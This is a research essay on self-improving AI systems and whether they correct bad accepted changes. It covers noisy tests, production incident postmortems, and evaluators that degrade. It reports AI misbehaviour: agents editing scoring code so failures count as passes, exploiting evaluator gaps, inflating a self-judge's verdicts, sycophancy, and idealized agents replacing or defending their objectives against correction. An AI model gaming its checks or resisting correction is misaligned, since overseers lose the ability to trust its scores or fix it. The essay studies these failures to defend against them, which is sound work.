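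The theorems cover only one simple algorithm on one artificial problem, although Antipov and Doerr are optimistic that similar results hold elsewhere. For noise that can flip several digits at once, their proof requires the noise to be weaker than the algorithm's own alterations, but in their experiments storing scores also worked with stronger noise. They cite earlier proofs that a different algorithm, modeled on ant colonies, essentially can't find shortest paths with random travel times if it stores its scores, but copes well if it measures again.

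Re-evaluation in these theorems also means replacing one noisy score with another instead of combining the two, so the theorems don't show that a well-designed re-test is harmful. Keeping several candidates is another defense against noise. *Already Moderate Population Sizes Provably Yield Strong Robustness to Noise* (2024) reports that even moderately large groups of candidates tolerate much more noise than a single candidate does.

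Noise rarely makes a solution look too good on LeadingOnes, but in the running example it raises the agent's score as often as it lowers it. Each lucky edit that passes raises the stored score. If the stored score reaches 32 while the true average is still 25, an edit that really gains a task will pass only about once in 460 attempts. The agent then has to measure its incumbent again, or it will reject nearly every improvement it finds.

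## Continual measurement while the system is in use

*Continual measurement* is the testing of the incumbent that happens as people use or train a system, without anyone deciding to re-examine a particular change. It makes the strongest case for self-correction, because a loss in an ability that the system uses constantly shows up even if nobody suspects the change that caused it. For example, if an edit stops a coding agent from saving files, nearly every task fails from then on.

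Smaller losses take longer to detect, but daily use supplies far more tasks than a test set does. Suppose the agent in the running example handles 1,000 tasks a day and has so far solved half of them. A check with a 5 percent false-alarm rate then has an 80 percent chance of detecting a loss of ten tasks in 50 after about 40 tasks, or one hour. Detecting a loss of one task in 50 with the same probability takes about 3,900 tasks, or four days. The agent's own acceptance test lets a third of such losses through.

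Like the success-story algorithm, this check can't distinguish harder tasks from a worse agent. It also gives no indication of which change made the agent worse.

### Errors that enter and leave

A simple model shows how a system can keep accepting bad changes without getting steadily worse. Suppose bad changes enter at an average rate of a per period, and each one in place has a probability d of being found and removed in each period. If b is the average number in place at the end of one period, the average at the end of the next is

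(1 − d) × b + a.

The number of bad changes stops growing when removals balance arrivals, which happens at b = a/d. With a = 0.5 and d = 0.25, it settles at 2. A system that starts with no bad changes averages 1.4 after four periods and 1.9 after ten. With d = 0, the number grows without limit, reaching 5 after ten periods and 50 after a hundred.

These figures are illustrative. If bad changes arrive independently of one another, the system, once settled, has none in place in about 14 percent of periods and four or more in another 14 percent. It usually has at least one bad change in place, but good changes can still raise its performance.

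The model assumes that a and d stay constant and that every bad change is equally easy to find. But an accepted change that weakened the measurement would lower d for every later error. Like the formula (1 − eu)ⁿ, the model also leaves out incomplete repairs, repairs that introduce new faults, and errors that ruin the system before someone finds them.

Unequal visibility alone changes the result. Suppose one bad change in ten has no effect that shows up in daily use. The number of visible bad changes settles at 1.8, while hidden ones accumulate at 0.05 per period. The two numbers are equal after 36 periods, and after 1,000 periods there are 50 hidden bad changes.

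### Reweighting every version

In *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings*, Feng (2020) turned continual measurement into an approval rule for medical software. The method, learning-to-approve, is meant for patients who change over time, whereas the earlier policies against bio-creep assume that patients stay much the same.

In each period, the software's maker may propose a new version, and the software receives a batch of new cases with known outcomes. Several approval strategies run side by side. One always adopts the latest version, one tests each version statistically, one gradually shifts weight toward versions with low recent losses, and one never makes a prediction at all. Each strategy spreads its weight over the versions proposed so far, and learning-to-approve then weights the strategies by their results:

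new weight ∝ old weight × e^(−λ × loss on the new cases).

The constant λ sets the speed of adjustment and averaged 1.6 in Feng's simulations. At that speed, if one strategy's loss is 0.3 higher than another's, its weight relative to the other falls by 38 percent each period, and less than 1 percent is left after ten periods. The software's prediction is a weighted average of the versions' predictions, so a bad version can lose its influence without anyone identifying it as a mistake.

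The software can also abstain, at a fixed and known cost, for instance by referring the patient to a doctor. This option makes a guarantee possible:

average expected loss per period ≤ cost of abstaining + a chosen margin.

The guarantee holds whatever versions the maker proposes. It requires that the recorded outcome is correct for every monitored case, that the monitored cases represent the patient population, and that there is a known limit on how much this population can change from one period to the next.

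Unlike an error budget, Feng's guarantee allows any number of false acceptances and limits only the average loss. If abstaining has a loss of 0.10 and the margin is 0.06, the software may have a loss of 0.20 in half the periods and 0.12 in the other half. Since a loss can be at most 1, one disastrous period in 50 adds no more than 0.02 to the average. Averaging is sensible for errors the system recovers from, but it gives far too little weight to an error that ends the chain.

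In Feng's simulations, the best fixed strategy depended on the setting. In one setting, the data changed whenever the statistical test approved a new version, so that the version immediately did worse than abstaining. Learning-to-approve with 12 strategies did about as well as or better than the best of four fixed strategies in all four settings. It abstained more often when performance kept dropping and less often when the data were stable.

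Feng also tried the method on ten years of intensive-care records, with a model that predicted deaths in hospital. Without updates, the model's loss rose from 0.08 to 0.10. Adopting every quarterly update unchecked gave the lowest average loss, 0.075, while learning-to-approve achieved about 0.08 and moved steadily toward unchecked adoption. On Yelp reviews, the average error of a model that predicted star ratings rose from 0.85 to 1.15 stars when nobody updated it. Refusing all changes is therefore also unsafe when conditions change.

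The method would be harder to apply to an agent that acts. Every version of a diagnostic program can make a prediction for the same patient, and the outcome shows which were right. Feng excludes programs that predict the effect of a treatment, because nobody can observe how the same patient would have fared without it. An agent that issues refunds has a similar problem, since only one version can deal with a given customer. Each version would handle only some of the customers, leaving less evidence about each version.

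### Two Go programs, with and without a gate

DeepMind removed an acceptance test from a working self-training loop. Its programs AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero learn by playing against themselves. Before each move, a search uses the program's neural network to explore continuations, and it usually finds a better move than the network would choose alone. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues explain in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* that training adjusts the network to predict the search's choices and the winner of each game. The adjusted network then guides the next searches.

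In AlphaGo Zero, the best network so far generated all the training games, according to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017). After each round of training, the new network played a match against the best one and replaced it only if it won 55 percent of the games. AlphaZero trains a single network continually and uses the latest version to generate the next games, without a match to check whether it is better than the one before.

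AlphaZero beat a version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days, by 60 games to 40. The gate was evidently not necessary for strong play, but we can't tell from this match whether removing it helped. AlphaZero had trained on twice as many positions and, unlike AlphaGo Zero, didn't use the symmetry of the Go board. A score of 60 is also only two standard deviations above an even result. AlphaGo Zero had also learned smoothly with its gate, without the forgetting that earlier research had led people to expect.

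Later updates can correct a bad one in this loop because the rules of Go determine the winner, whatever the network predicts. The training signal comes from comparing the network's prediction at each position with the search and the final result. The win rate can't provide this signal, because a program that plays itself wins half its games at any strength. Each update also changes the network only slightly, so later ones can reverse it, much as the loop that adjusted a numerical integration setting could undo a wrong adjustment.

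The programs could not change the rules, the search procedure or the training code. Their record supports ungated learning where the objective is exact and every game tests the program against it, but it is weaker evidence about an agent that rewrites its own tools.

### Faults that reached the public

No fixed set of rules determines whether a chatbot's answer is good. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) and Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) and *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026) all describe changes that passed the company's checks and then made a deployed model worse. In all three cases, engineers made the changes, read the complaints, looked for the causes and reversed the damage, so none of them shows a system correcting itself.

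| Change | Went live | Undone or fixed | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | April 24, 2025 | April 29, 2025 | 5 |
| Claude requests sent to the wrong servers | August 5, 2025 | September 4, 2025 | 30 |
| Claude output corrupted | August 25, 2025 | September 2, 2025 | 8 |
| Fault in how Claude selects words | August 25 or 26, 2025 | September 4 to 12, 2025 | 9 to 18 |
| Claude Code reasons less by default | March 4, 2026 | April 7, 2026 | 34 |
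| Claude Code loses its earlier reasoning | March 26, 2026 | April 10, 2026 | 15 |
| Claude Code gives shorter answers | April 16, 2026 | April 20, 2026 | 4 |

The update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, made it sycophantic. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts and encouraged anger and impulsive actions. OpenAI's tests before the release had generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and released the update. By April 27, early use and user feedback had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began a full rollback the next day.

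The trial with users had the same weakness as the training. The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signals, and OpenAI used the same kind of rating to judge the trial. A model that learns to please its raters may do well on both. The ratings could have stayed favorable even if OpenAI had kept measuring them, so the repair depended on people looking at other evidence. OpenAI also suspects that the fault came from a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial alone.

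Anthropic's 2025 faults came from the computers and software that run Claude rather than from new versions of the model. The first fault initially affected 0.8 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. On August 29, a routine change in how the company distributed traffic made the fault more common. It affected 16 percent of requests in the worst hour, on August 31.

The number of requests needed to detect the fault depends heavily on the share of requests it affects. For a rough calculation, suppose that half of all requests normally succeed and that the fault lowered the success rate by 50 percentage points on the requests it affected. If it affected 0.8 percent of requests, the overall rate would fall by 0.4 points, and the check described above would need about 97,000 requests to detect the drop. If it affected 16 percent, the check would need about 240.

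Claude receives enough requests for either, but nobody has a reliable verdict on each answer. When three overlapping faults made Claude's answers worse in 2025, Anthropic at first couldn't distinguish user complaints from normal variation, and the faults' different symptoms made the complaints confusing. Its evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Releasing changes to a small group first also failed to prevent the faults. Anthropic announced on September 12, in its status log *Model output quality* (2025), that it had identified the root causes, 38 days after the first fault began.

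A repair exposed one of these faults. In December 2024, engineers added a workaround for an error in how Claude selected words. The following August, they rewrote the code and removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the cause. The workaround had been hiding a deeper fault, which then began to affect users. The entry-and-removal model leaves out faults that repairs expose.

After the incident, Anthropic said it would run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve its customers. Tests run on other systems can't detect that live requests are going to the wrong server.

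The 2026 faults affected Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In the first, Anthropic deliberately traded some intelligence for speed by reducing the agent's default amount of reasoning. Its tests had correctly shown slightly lower intelligence, but the company misjudged its users, who preferred the slower, more capable setting.

The second was a programming error. The agent was supposed to discard old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour, but it kept discarding it at every turn, so it seemed forgetful. The change had passed reviews by people and software, several kinds of automated test, and use by the company's own staff. Two unrelated experiments helped hide the fault inside the company, and engineers took more than a week to find the cause.

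Anthropic later asked two of its models to review the faulty code. Given enough of the surrounding code, Claude Opus 4.7 found the error and the older Opus 4.6 did not. This supports the view that an improving system can get better at finding its earlier mistakes, which would raise d over time. However, the engineers already knew which code to submit, and one success doesn't show how often the newer model would raise false alarms.

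The third fault closely resembles the running example. Engineers added an instruction to keep answers short, ran tests for several weeks and saw no decline. While investigating the complaints, they used a broader set of tests to measure the effect of removing individual lines from the instructions. One test showed a 3 percent drop caused by the instruction to keep answers short, so they removed it. Complaints from users had revealed the problem, but the engineers had to re-test the system to find the responsible line.

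### How long errors stay, and how fast changes come

Apart from the deliberate trade-off, the faults in the table lasted about 13 days on average, using the longest duration for each. In the simple model, the average time in place is 1/d, so d would be about 7.5 percent per day. This estimate is too optimistic for bad changes in general, because such a table can include only faults that someone has found. The companies also chose which incidents to describe.

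Even a 13-day delay in finding errors becomes more serious when changes come faster. If one accepted change in 100 is bad and a system accepts one change a day, an average of 0.13 undetected bad changes are in place at any time. At 100 accepted changes a day, the average is 13, and about 1,300 later changes may build on an error before anyone finds it. If a system speeds up its own improvement without also speeding up detection, the number of undetected errors will rise even if its acceptance test is as good as before.

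More tasks per day would help reveal sooner any losses that show up in a success rate. They would help less when users need time to notice a problem or engineers need time to trace it.

### What daily use measures

Continual measurement works best for abilities that the system uses often and whose failures someone can see, such as code that doesn't run, a forgotten instruction, or Thai characters in an English answer. It also works well for detecting a general loss of skill, if the loss is large enough to stand out from the usual variation in tasks and complaints.

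Continual measurement does not detect useless changes, such as the line about working with care, because they cause no decline. It also takes a long time to detect losses in rarely used abilities. Suppose the agent has to restore a project from a backup once in 10,000 tasks, which works out to once every ten days, and an edit lowers its success rate at this from 90 to 50 percent. Its overall success rate falls by only 0.004 percentage points. Even someone who recorded only the restorations would need about eight of them, or 80 days, to have a good chance of noticing the decline.

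Measurements from daily use can also mislead. Users may welcome flattery, and they rarely check finished code for security holes. An agent that overwrites files without asking looks better until someone records failures caused by the lost files.

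## Accepted changes that damage the evaluator

Re-tests, rollback and continual measurement all need an evaluator that still works. An accepted change can damage the evaluator as well as the agent, and if that damage hides the harm the change does, nothing will prompt anyone to undo it. The result is a *one-way ratchet*, in which an error stays because the means of finding or undoing it are gone.

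A ratchet needs three conditions:

1. The change makes the evaluator less able to detect the harm that this same change does.
2. Later decisions rely on the damaged evaluator.
3. There is no *reference evaluator*, meaning one that the system cannot change and that someone uses to check the working one.

If any of these is missing, a later evaluation can still reveal the error. Suppose an edit removes a check for security holes and also makes the agent much slower. The evaluator can still measure speed, so a re-test may reject the edit, and undoing it restores the check.

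### Edits to the scoring code

Suppose the agent in the running example can also edit the script that scores its 50 tasks. Some tests run slowly, so the agent changes the script to count a task as solved when its tests run out of time. The agent solves 25 tasks, and the tests for four others always time out, so its score rises from 25 to 29 although it solves no more tasks than before.

A re-test would often remove the useless line about working with care, but the timeout rule would pass every re-test. If each version runs with its own script, restoring the old script appears to lose four tasks, so the acceptance test rejects the repair. Any later edit that makes the tests hang will look like an improvement.

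Zhang and colleagues report that one variant of their Darwin Gödel Machine raised its score by defeating a check.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes how a loop behaves when its evaluator is faulty. In one case, a corrupted label marked an agent's correct warnings about missing tax clauses as false alarms. To eliminate these supposed errors, the loop deleted the tax rules from the agent's prompt, which raised the agent's score but made it worse at the task. In another case, a fault in the code that read the results caused the acceptance test to rate a gutted prompt above every legitimate candidate.

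Either fault would have produced one wrong number in a single evaluation, but in the loop each led to a lasting change to the agent. Neither case is a full ratchet, because no accepted change had caused the faults.

### Judges trained on the system's own work

Many tasks have no scoring script, so a language model judges the answers. A judge trained on the system's answers may come to favor their faults. The survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) cites studies in which models' preference for their own output and their political bias grew over rounds of self-training.

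*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) measured how far a judge's verdicts can depart from the truth. A 4-billion-parameter model answered 1,319 school arithmetic problems, and the same model judged the answers without seeing the correct ones. Training on these verdicts raised the share of answers that passed from 71.6 to 93.8 percent, while true accuracy stayed at about 20 percent. In a control run that differed only in rewarding answers that matched the correct ones, accuracy rose by 3 points and the judge's verdicts did not become inflated.

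The effect was larger when the judge had passed more wrong answers before training. This judge had passed 65 percent of them. A judge based on a different model had passed only 13 percent, so there was less to exploit and its verdicts became less inflated. The gap also shrank to between 9 and 13 points when the first model wrote out its reasoning and already solved most of the problems. Training did little harm to true accuracy in these experiments, so the changes were mostly useless rather than harmful.

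More samples from the same judge don't help. Suppose a system removes any stored skill whose measured success rate is below 50 percent, and its judge passes a fifth of all failures. A skill that succeeds 40 percent of the time then has a measured rate of

0.40 + 0.60 × 0.20 = 52 percent.

More measurements only make this wrong figure more precise. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* reports a similar formal result for skill libraries. Once the judge's error rate passes a threshold, no number of extra samples can make it remove bad skills reliably again.

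Retraining a judge doesn't always make it worse. In *J-Zero* (2026), one component sets problems, another solves them, and a judge adapts along with both. On RM-Bench, an outside benchmark in which a judge picks the better of two answers, the judge's accuracy rose from 92.61 to 93.95 percent. The gain came from the hard pairs, which test whether a polished style can hide a flawed answer. Accuracy on these rose from 85.08 to 89.85 percent, while accuracy on easy pairs fell slightly. The benchmark doesn't measure how well the judge evaluates the solver's answers, where a blind spot would be most likely to develop.

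### Changes of the objective

A change of objective can satisfy the first two conditions at once if the new objective is also used to judge the change. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) proves this for an idealized agent. At every step, the agent chooses an action and the utility function its next version will use. Each step has a utility between 0 and 1, and a discount factor γ gives later steps less weight.

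Suppose the agent values each future step by the utility function it will have by then. It can switch to a function that assigns 1 to everything, and the value of doing so is

1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ).

Everitt and colleagues give the example of a chess-playing agent that finds a bug allowing it to replace its goal with a constant 1. This is the highest value possible, so the switch is optimal whatever the agent does afterwards. Every later game counts as a complete success under the new goal, even if the agent loses them all.

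An agent that values winning at chess will reject a change that would make it stop caring about chess, because its next version would win fewer games. This holds if the agent judges the future by its current utility function and correctly predicts what its next version will do. Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent choosing optimally in this way makes only modifications that are harmless by its original objective.

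They also consider an agent that ignores how a modification affects its later choices. Such an agent is indifferent between harmless and ruinous modifications, so it may damage itself by accident. An acceptance test that scores only the next batch of tasks has the same weakness, because it doesn't measure how an edit affects later decisions.

The proof requires an agent that chooses perfectly, so it doesn't apply to the imperfect optimizers that Tětek and colleagues studied. It also covers only changes to the utility function. The chess agent could still edit the scoring code by altering the program that reports the results.

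Judging changes by the current objective prevents the agent from adopting a harmful new one, but it also preserves an objective that was harmful from the start. The agent will resist attempts to correct that objective, so it will remain unless someone outside the agent can change it.

### A tipping point

The simple model of continual measurement assumed that the chance of finding a bad change stays constant. Suppose instead that each bad change in place weakens detection a little. Let B be the number in place, and let the chance of finding and removing each one in a given period be

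d = 0.25 − 0.01B,

or zero once B reaches 25. If a new bad changes arrive per period, the number after the next period is

B + a − (0.25 − 0.01B) × B.

These figures are illustrative, not measured, but they allow a kind of failure that the earlier model didn't. As errors accumulate, removals first increase because the evaluator has more to find. They peak at 1.56 per period, when B is 12.5, then fall because the weaker detection outweighs the larger number of errors to find.

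With a = 0.5, errors arrive and are removed at the same rate at two levels: about 2.2 errors, which is stable, and about 22.8, which is a tipping point. A system with 20 errors recovers and has fewer than five after 18 periods. A system with 24 passes 25 after four periods, then finds no errors and gains one every two periods.

| Bad changes arriving per period | Stable level | Tipping point |
|---|---|---|
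| 0.5 | 2.2 | 22.8 |
| 1.0 | 5 | 20 |
| 1.5 | 10 | 15 |
| 1.6 | None | None |

Faster change alone can therefore end self-correction. If a system accepts changes a little over three times as fast, with the same share of bad ones, it moves from the first row to the last. Starting with no errors, it then takes about 146 periods to reach 25. It spends 94 of those periods between 10 and 15 errors, so for most of that time the number seems to have settled.

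A single damaging change can also eliminate the stable level. With a = 0.5, this happens if the change lowers the starting detection rate from 25 percent to less than about 14 percent. The straight-line decline in d is a simplification, because most bad changes probably don't affect the evaluator at all and a few may disable it completely.

### Judges that give everything the same score

An evaluator can stop working without producing an error message. Wang and Qi found this on their own platform, in a judge that decided whether a set of agent records was varied enough for training. The records came from a few starting tasks. The judge's instructions were to reward a large number of different tasks and lower the score if a few dominated.

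In the deployed setting, the judge gave a score of 0.250 in all 40 runs, whether the most common task supplied a third of the examples or more than four fifths. It gave the same score when the researchers deleted all information about dominance from its prompt. In nine of the 37 configurations they tested, the score was the same at all four levels of dominance.

All nine used the smallest of three judge models, which was the one in production. That model also ran most of the configurations, so the count alone is weak evidence, but both larger models responded to dominance when given identical inputs.

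Wang and Qi didn't trace these failures to an accepted change, but their results show how one could cause them, because the judge's behavior depended on the agent it was judging. For record sets built from three tasks, the judge did not respond to dominance with a four-tool agent but tracked it perfectly with a six-tool agent. With four, five or eight tasks, it failed with the six-tool agent too. An edit to an agent's tools could therefore make a judge fail even if the judge itself is unchanged.

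They recommend two inexpensive checks:

- **Delete the signal.** Remove the property that the judge is supposed to assess, run both versions, and see whether the scores differ. Their test took 40 calls. It needs repeating whenever the model, the prompt or the request format changes.
- **Check the guarantees.** For each technical setting that the judge depends on, send an input whose result would differ if the setting had no effect. Three of their settings failed. In one case, the company's gateway dropped the required output format without reporting it.

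A more exact instruction also helped. When the prompt capped the score at 0.10 if one task supplied more than half of the examples, the judge gave a score of 0.10 or lower in all 30 runs. With the original wording, it had never scored that low on the same inputs.

These checks detect a judge that ignores its input, but not one that is merely inaccurate. To assess accuracy, Wang and Qi measure *verifier strength*, the correlation between a judge's pass-or-fail verdicts and those of a trusted reference. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for a judge that always gives the same verdict. On 80 recorded runs of the airline agent, a language-model judge scored 0.70 (confidence interval 0.36 to 1.00).

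The interval is wide because the judge's mistakes were not independent. All four bad runs that it passed came from a single task. To show that a judge wrongly passes no more than 5 percent of failures, it must be tested on about 59 different failed tasks and reject them all.

Wang and Qi also tried to measure the effect of weaker judges by flipping the reference's verdicts at random. When the verdicts carried no information, the chosen change was 6.7 percentage points worse than a perfect judge's choice. The trend was not statistically significant, and the candidates were so similar that even a random choice could lose only about 6.9 points. Random mistakes are less dangerous than a bias that consistently favors the same kind of bad change.

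### A biased evaluator and a strict test

Lonkar simulated that kind of bias in 3,000 campaigns of ten candidates each. Each candidate was equally likely to be good (a true effect of +0.25) or harmful (−0.10). The acceptance test had an error budget for the whole campaign and required clear evidence of a gain of at least 0.05. The evaluator added a constant bias to every measured gain.

With a bias of 0.25, the test accepted at least one harmful candidate in 2,997 of the 3,000 campaigns. By chance, about three campaigns would have contained no harmful candidate, so the test failed almost everywhere it could. A harmful change appeared to gain

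−0.10 + 0.25 = 0.15,

which is well above the required 0.05. With a bias of 0.10, harmful changes appeared to gain nothing, and the test accepted none. Raising the sample from 5,000 to 80,000 observations per measurement made no difference.

The rule that Lonkar proposes corrects for the bias before deciding. It scores a second fresh sample with both the working evaluator and a reference procedure, such as blinded human graders, and accepts a candidate only if

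(lower limit on the measured gain) − (upper limit on the evaluator's bias) ≥ 0.05.

This rule accepted no harmful candidates in these campaigns. At a bias of 0.25, it accepted 65.7 percent of the good ones with samples of 5,000, and all of them with samples of 20,000 or more.

The correction works only if the sample used for it resembles the main sample. In another simulation, the evaluator's bias was 0.25 on the main sample but only 0.05 on the correction sample. The rule then accepted a harmful candidate in all 3,000 campaigns.

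It also needs a lot of data. By Lonkar's conservative formula, it needs about 85,000 observations for the first candidate and 232,000 for the hundredth to have a good chance of accepting a change whose true gain is 0.10 above the requirement. Measuring the bias takes four fifths of those observations.

### An evaluator the system cannot change

The most direct protection is to keep an evaluator out of the system's reach, as Wu and colleagues do with their protected layer. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) recommends requiring approval for changes to evaluators or to the procedure for accepting changes, from an authority that the proposed change cannot modify or replace. An edit that lets new skills skip a security check can affect every later update, whereas one that weakens a single skill affects only the tasks that use it.

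A reference evaluator doesn't have to be very good to prevent the runaway case. Suppose that in the tipping-point model it keeps the chance of finding each error at or above a minimum. With a = 0.5, a minimum just above 2.2 percent per period is enough to remove the tipping point. With a minimum of 3 percent, even a system with 50 errors recovers, although recovery depends entirely on the reference for about the first 60 periods. This assumes the reference can detect every kind of error at least some of the time.

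Using a different judge doesn't guarantee that. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* warns that judges trained on the same data may have correlated biases, and that a system may behave differently when it expects an evaluation. Write-protecting the scoring code still leaves its inputs exposed, as in the chess agent's case.

An intact evaluator can still accept changes that make an agent worse if it measures too little. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves this for benchmarks with a time limit. Suppose an agent can solve 50 tasks with unlimited time, but only 25 of them within the limit. Each accepted change speeds up one of the slow tasks enough to meet the limit, but makes the agent fail another slow task entirely. After 12 changes, the agent solves 37 tasks within the limit, but the number it can solve with unlimited time has fallen to 38.

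Each step raised the score by one and lowered the agent's true ability by one. A test with a longer limit exposes the loss, so this isn't a ratchet. *The Self-Improvement Problem* recommends a short limit for everyday decisions and an occasional evaluation with a longer one. It is an open question how fast such losses can grow when a system adapts to the timing of the longer evaluations.

### Scoring the same versions twice

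When both the agent and its evaluator have changed, a rise in the score doesn't show which of them caused it. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* therefore recommends saving old versions of the agent and scoring them with both the old and the new evaluator. Suppose that, after the timeout edit, the agent in the running example makes a genuine improvement of one task:

| | Old scoring script | New scoring script |
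|---|---|---|
| Old agent | 25 | 29 |
| New agent | 26 | 30 |

The logged score rose from 25 to 30, but the agent gained only one task (compare the scores within either column). The other four points came from the new script (compare the scores within either row).

The table doesn't show which script is right, because a new evaluator may correct an old fault. Someone can find out by checking only the four tasks on which the scripts disagree, rather than all 50. This check won't find faults that both scripts share.

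A reference evaluator can also measure whether the acceptance test favors harmful candidates, even when the working evaluator shows nothing unusual, but only if the system saves the candidates it rejects. In an example from *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, one candidate acts harmfully in 10 percent of cases and another in 30 percent, for an average of 20 percent. If the acceptance test always picks the second, selection raises the rate of harmful behavior ten percentage points above that average.

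### Evaluators that change on purpose

Freezing the evaluator forever isn't a good answer either. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) distinguishes improvement against a fixed external evaluator, which converges and is easy to assess, from open-ended improvement, which also revises its own criteria and so has no fixed standard. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues found that a long search with a fixed evaluator stalled because the best agents all looked about the same. Their Red Queen Gödel Machine falls between these two approaches.

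In this system, agents edit their own code, and some serve as evaluators for the rest. The evaluators don't change between checkpoints. At each checkpoint, the current evaluator and its challengers judge a fixed set of real examples with known answers. A challenger replaces the current evaluator only if its lower confidence limit on this set is higher. Checkpoints become less frequent as the search continues, because each replacement requires retesting many agents.

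The system also erases every score the old evaluator gave. When Iacob and colleagues kept the old scores in a control experiment, a new evaluator barely changed the ranking. Replacing a damaged evaluator therefore repairs little if its old scores still determine which agents survive.

A panel of four automated reviewers accepted papers by writers developed this way 38.8 percent of the time, compared with 21.8 percent for writers developed with a fixed evaluator at similar cost. One of the four was the system's own reviewer, and no human judged the papers. In mathematics, the best agent averaged 4.33 out of 7, compared with 4.07 for a hand-built program, but produced fewer fully correct proofs.

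In the coding experiments, nine in ten accepted edits changed code that the programming agent and the reviewing agent shared. Iacob and colleagues see this as an advantage because one good edit can improve both. But one bad edit can also harm both the agent and the evaluator, which is how a ratchet begins. The fixed examples guard only against the kinds of harm they cover.

Real outcomes can take the place of such a set. In *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) let a model edit its working evaluator, while a real-world evaluator that the model couldn't edit occasionally checked some of its results. In one experiment, the model had to pack circles into a square without overlap. The first working evaluator didn't check for overlaps or for circles outside the square. The model exploited this and scored 35.46, but the real-world evaluator gave the solution 0.

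An edit to the working evaluator counted only if it resolved a disagreement with the real-world evaluator without breaking cases that already worked. The model added the missing checks, and both evaluators then gave a score of 2.607. Later the model found a solution whose circles overlapped by less than the working evaluator's tolerance, and the real-world evaluator again gave 0. The model tightened the tolerance and finished at 2.636, equal to the best known result.

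Here the system twice exploited its own evaluator but did no permanent damage, because the third condition for a ratchet never held. However, each repair came only after the exploit it fixed. As Luo and colleagues point out, agreement on the cases seen so far doesn't guarantee agreement on later ones. Geometry results can also be checked exactly and immediately, whereas an agent that gives advice or manages refunds may wait months for a real outcome, and its records may not show which decision caused it.

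Replacing the agent version used as the standard of comparison can also bring back bio-creep. Lonkar therefore suggests a *bridge test* that compares each new standard with the one it replaces. This limits the total loss to the sum of the permitted losses, but only while the tasks and scoring method stay the same.

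## Bad changes that later tests do not see

A bad change can pass every later test even when the evaluator works as designed. The failure it causes may be too rare to appear in testing, or may occur only when two changes interact and no test task involves both. The change may harm something nobody measures, or its only effect may be that the system misses later improvements. Repeating a test with the same blind spot as the original helps only with rare failures, and slowly.

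### Failures too rare to turn up

Suppose the agent in the running example accepts an edit that makes it tidy the project folder before each task. In one task out of 10,000, the folder holds the only copy of a user's work, and the agent deletes that copy. A test on 50 fresh tasks has a 0.5 percent chance of including such a case, and ten such tests together have a chance of about 5 percent.

If a version fails with probability p on each task, independently of the others, it gets through n tasks without a failure with probability

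(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn).

This drops to 5 percent when pn is about 3, so the number of clean trials needed for 95 percent confidence is

n ≈ 3/p.

Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. This test can also reject good versions. A version that fails half as often, once in 20,000 tasks, has a 78 percent chance of failing at least once in 30,000 trials. To pass 95 percent of the time, a version would have to fail only about once in 585,000 tasks.

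Detecting a rise in an existing failure rate takes even more data. If the current version fails once in 20,000 tasks and an edit doubles that rate, a check with a 5 percent false-alarm rate needs about 160,000 tasks to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the increase, even if the old rate is known exactly. In a chain of edits, the count also restarts after each accepted change, because the earlier failure-free results came from the previous version. Testing each of 100 versions on 30,000 tasks would take three million trials.

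In daily use, at 1,000 tasks a day, the deletion has a 95 percent chance of happening within 30 days. But when it happens, someone loses work, and the edit is only one of many possible causes.

The best response is to look for the failure instead of waiting for it. A tester who suspects the tidying step can build folders that contain unsaved work. If the agent deletes the work in one such folder out of ten, 30 trials will probably reveal the fault. A failure that has happened once is also easy to test for again. If the team saved the folder that triggered it, and every version from the faulty edit onward deletes the work every time, about seven runs can identify that edit among 100 stored versions. The team tests the middle version, then the middle of the half that must contain the edit, and so on.

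Some faults have a trigger that ordinary tasks never contain, so p is zero in testing and more trials will not reveal them. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, planted malicious code in copies of eight popular software projects and asked agents to turn the projects into tools. Such code can lie dormant in early tests and act only on a particular input. The agents could read the code, but they refused only 0.27 to 7.28 percent of the 371 samples, depending on the model. When told to assess the project's safety first, two of the models refused 68.5 and 69.0 percent. Reading the code can therefore expose a fault that running it would not, though these two models still missed almost a third.

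A system's own experience may be a poor guide to which rare failures it should test for. Pu and colleagues cite theoretical work in which models that repeatedly train on generated data lose uncommon patterns first. A system that takes its test ideas from generated data would tend to miss failures involving those patterns.

### Changes that fail only together

Even if each change is acceptable on its own, the whole may be unsafe, because some requirements depend on several parts at once. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example. One update to an agent adds Bob to the group allowed to use the stored bank accounts, and another adds a new account to the store. Each update is harmless alone, but together they give Bob access to the new account.

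To look for such cases, the researchers used established methods to generate updates to an agent's memory, prompts, skills and tools, with no attacker involved. For each request, they ran the original agent, the agent with each of two updates alone, and the agent with both. They considered a pair of updates only if the original agent was safe and each update alone kept it safe and useful. They counted the pair as a combined failure if the agent with both updates broke a safety rule. They also examined the agent's actions to confirm that the violation depended on both updates.

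| Benchmark | Eligible pairs | Combined failures | Left after re-testing the whole harness | Left with the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, banking tasks | 157 | 22 | 6 | 2 |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 11 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
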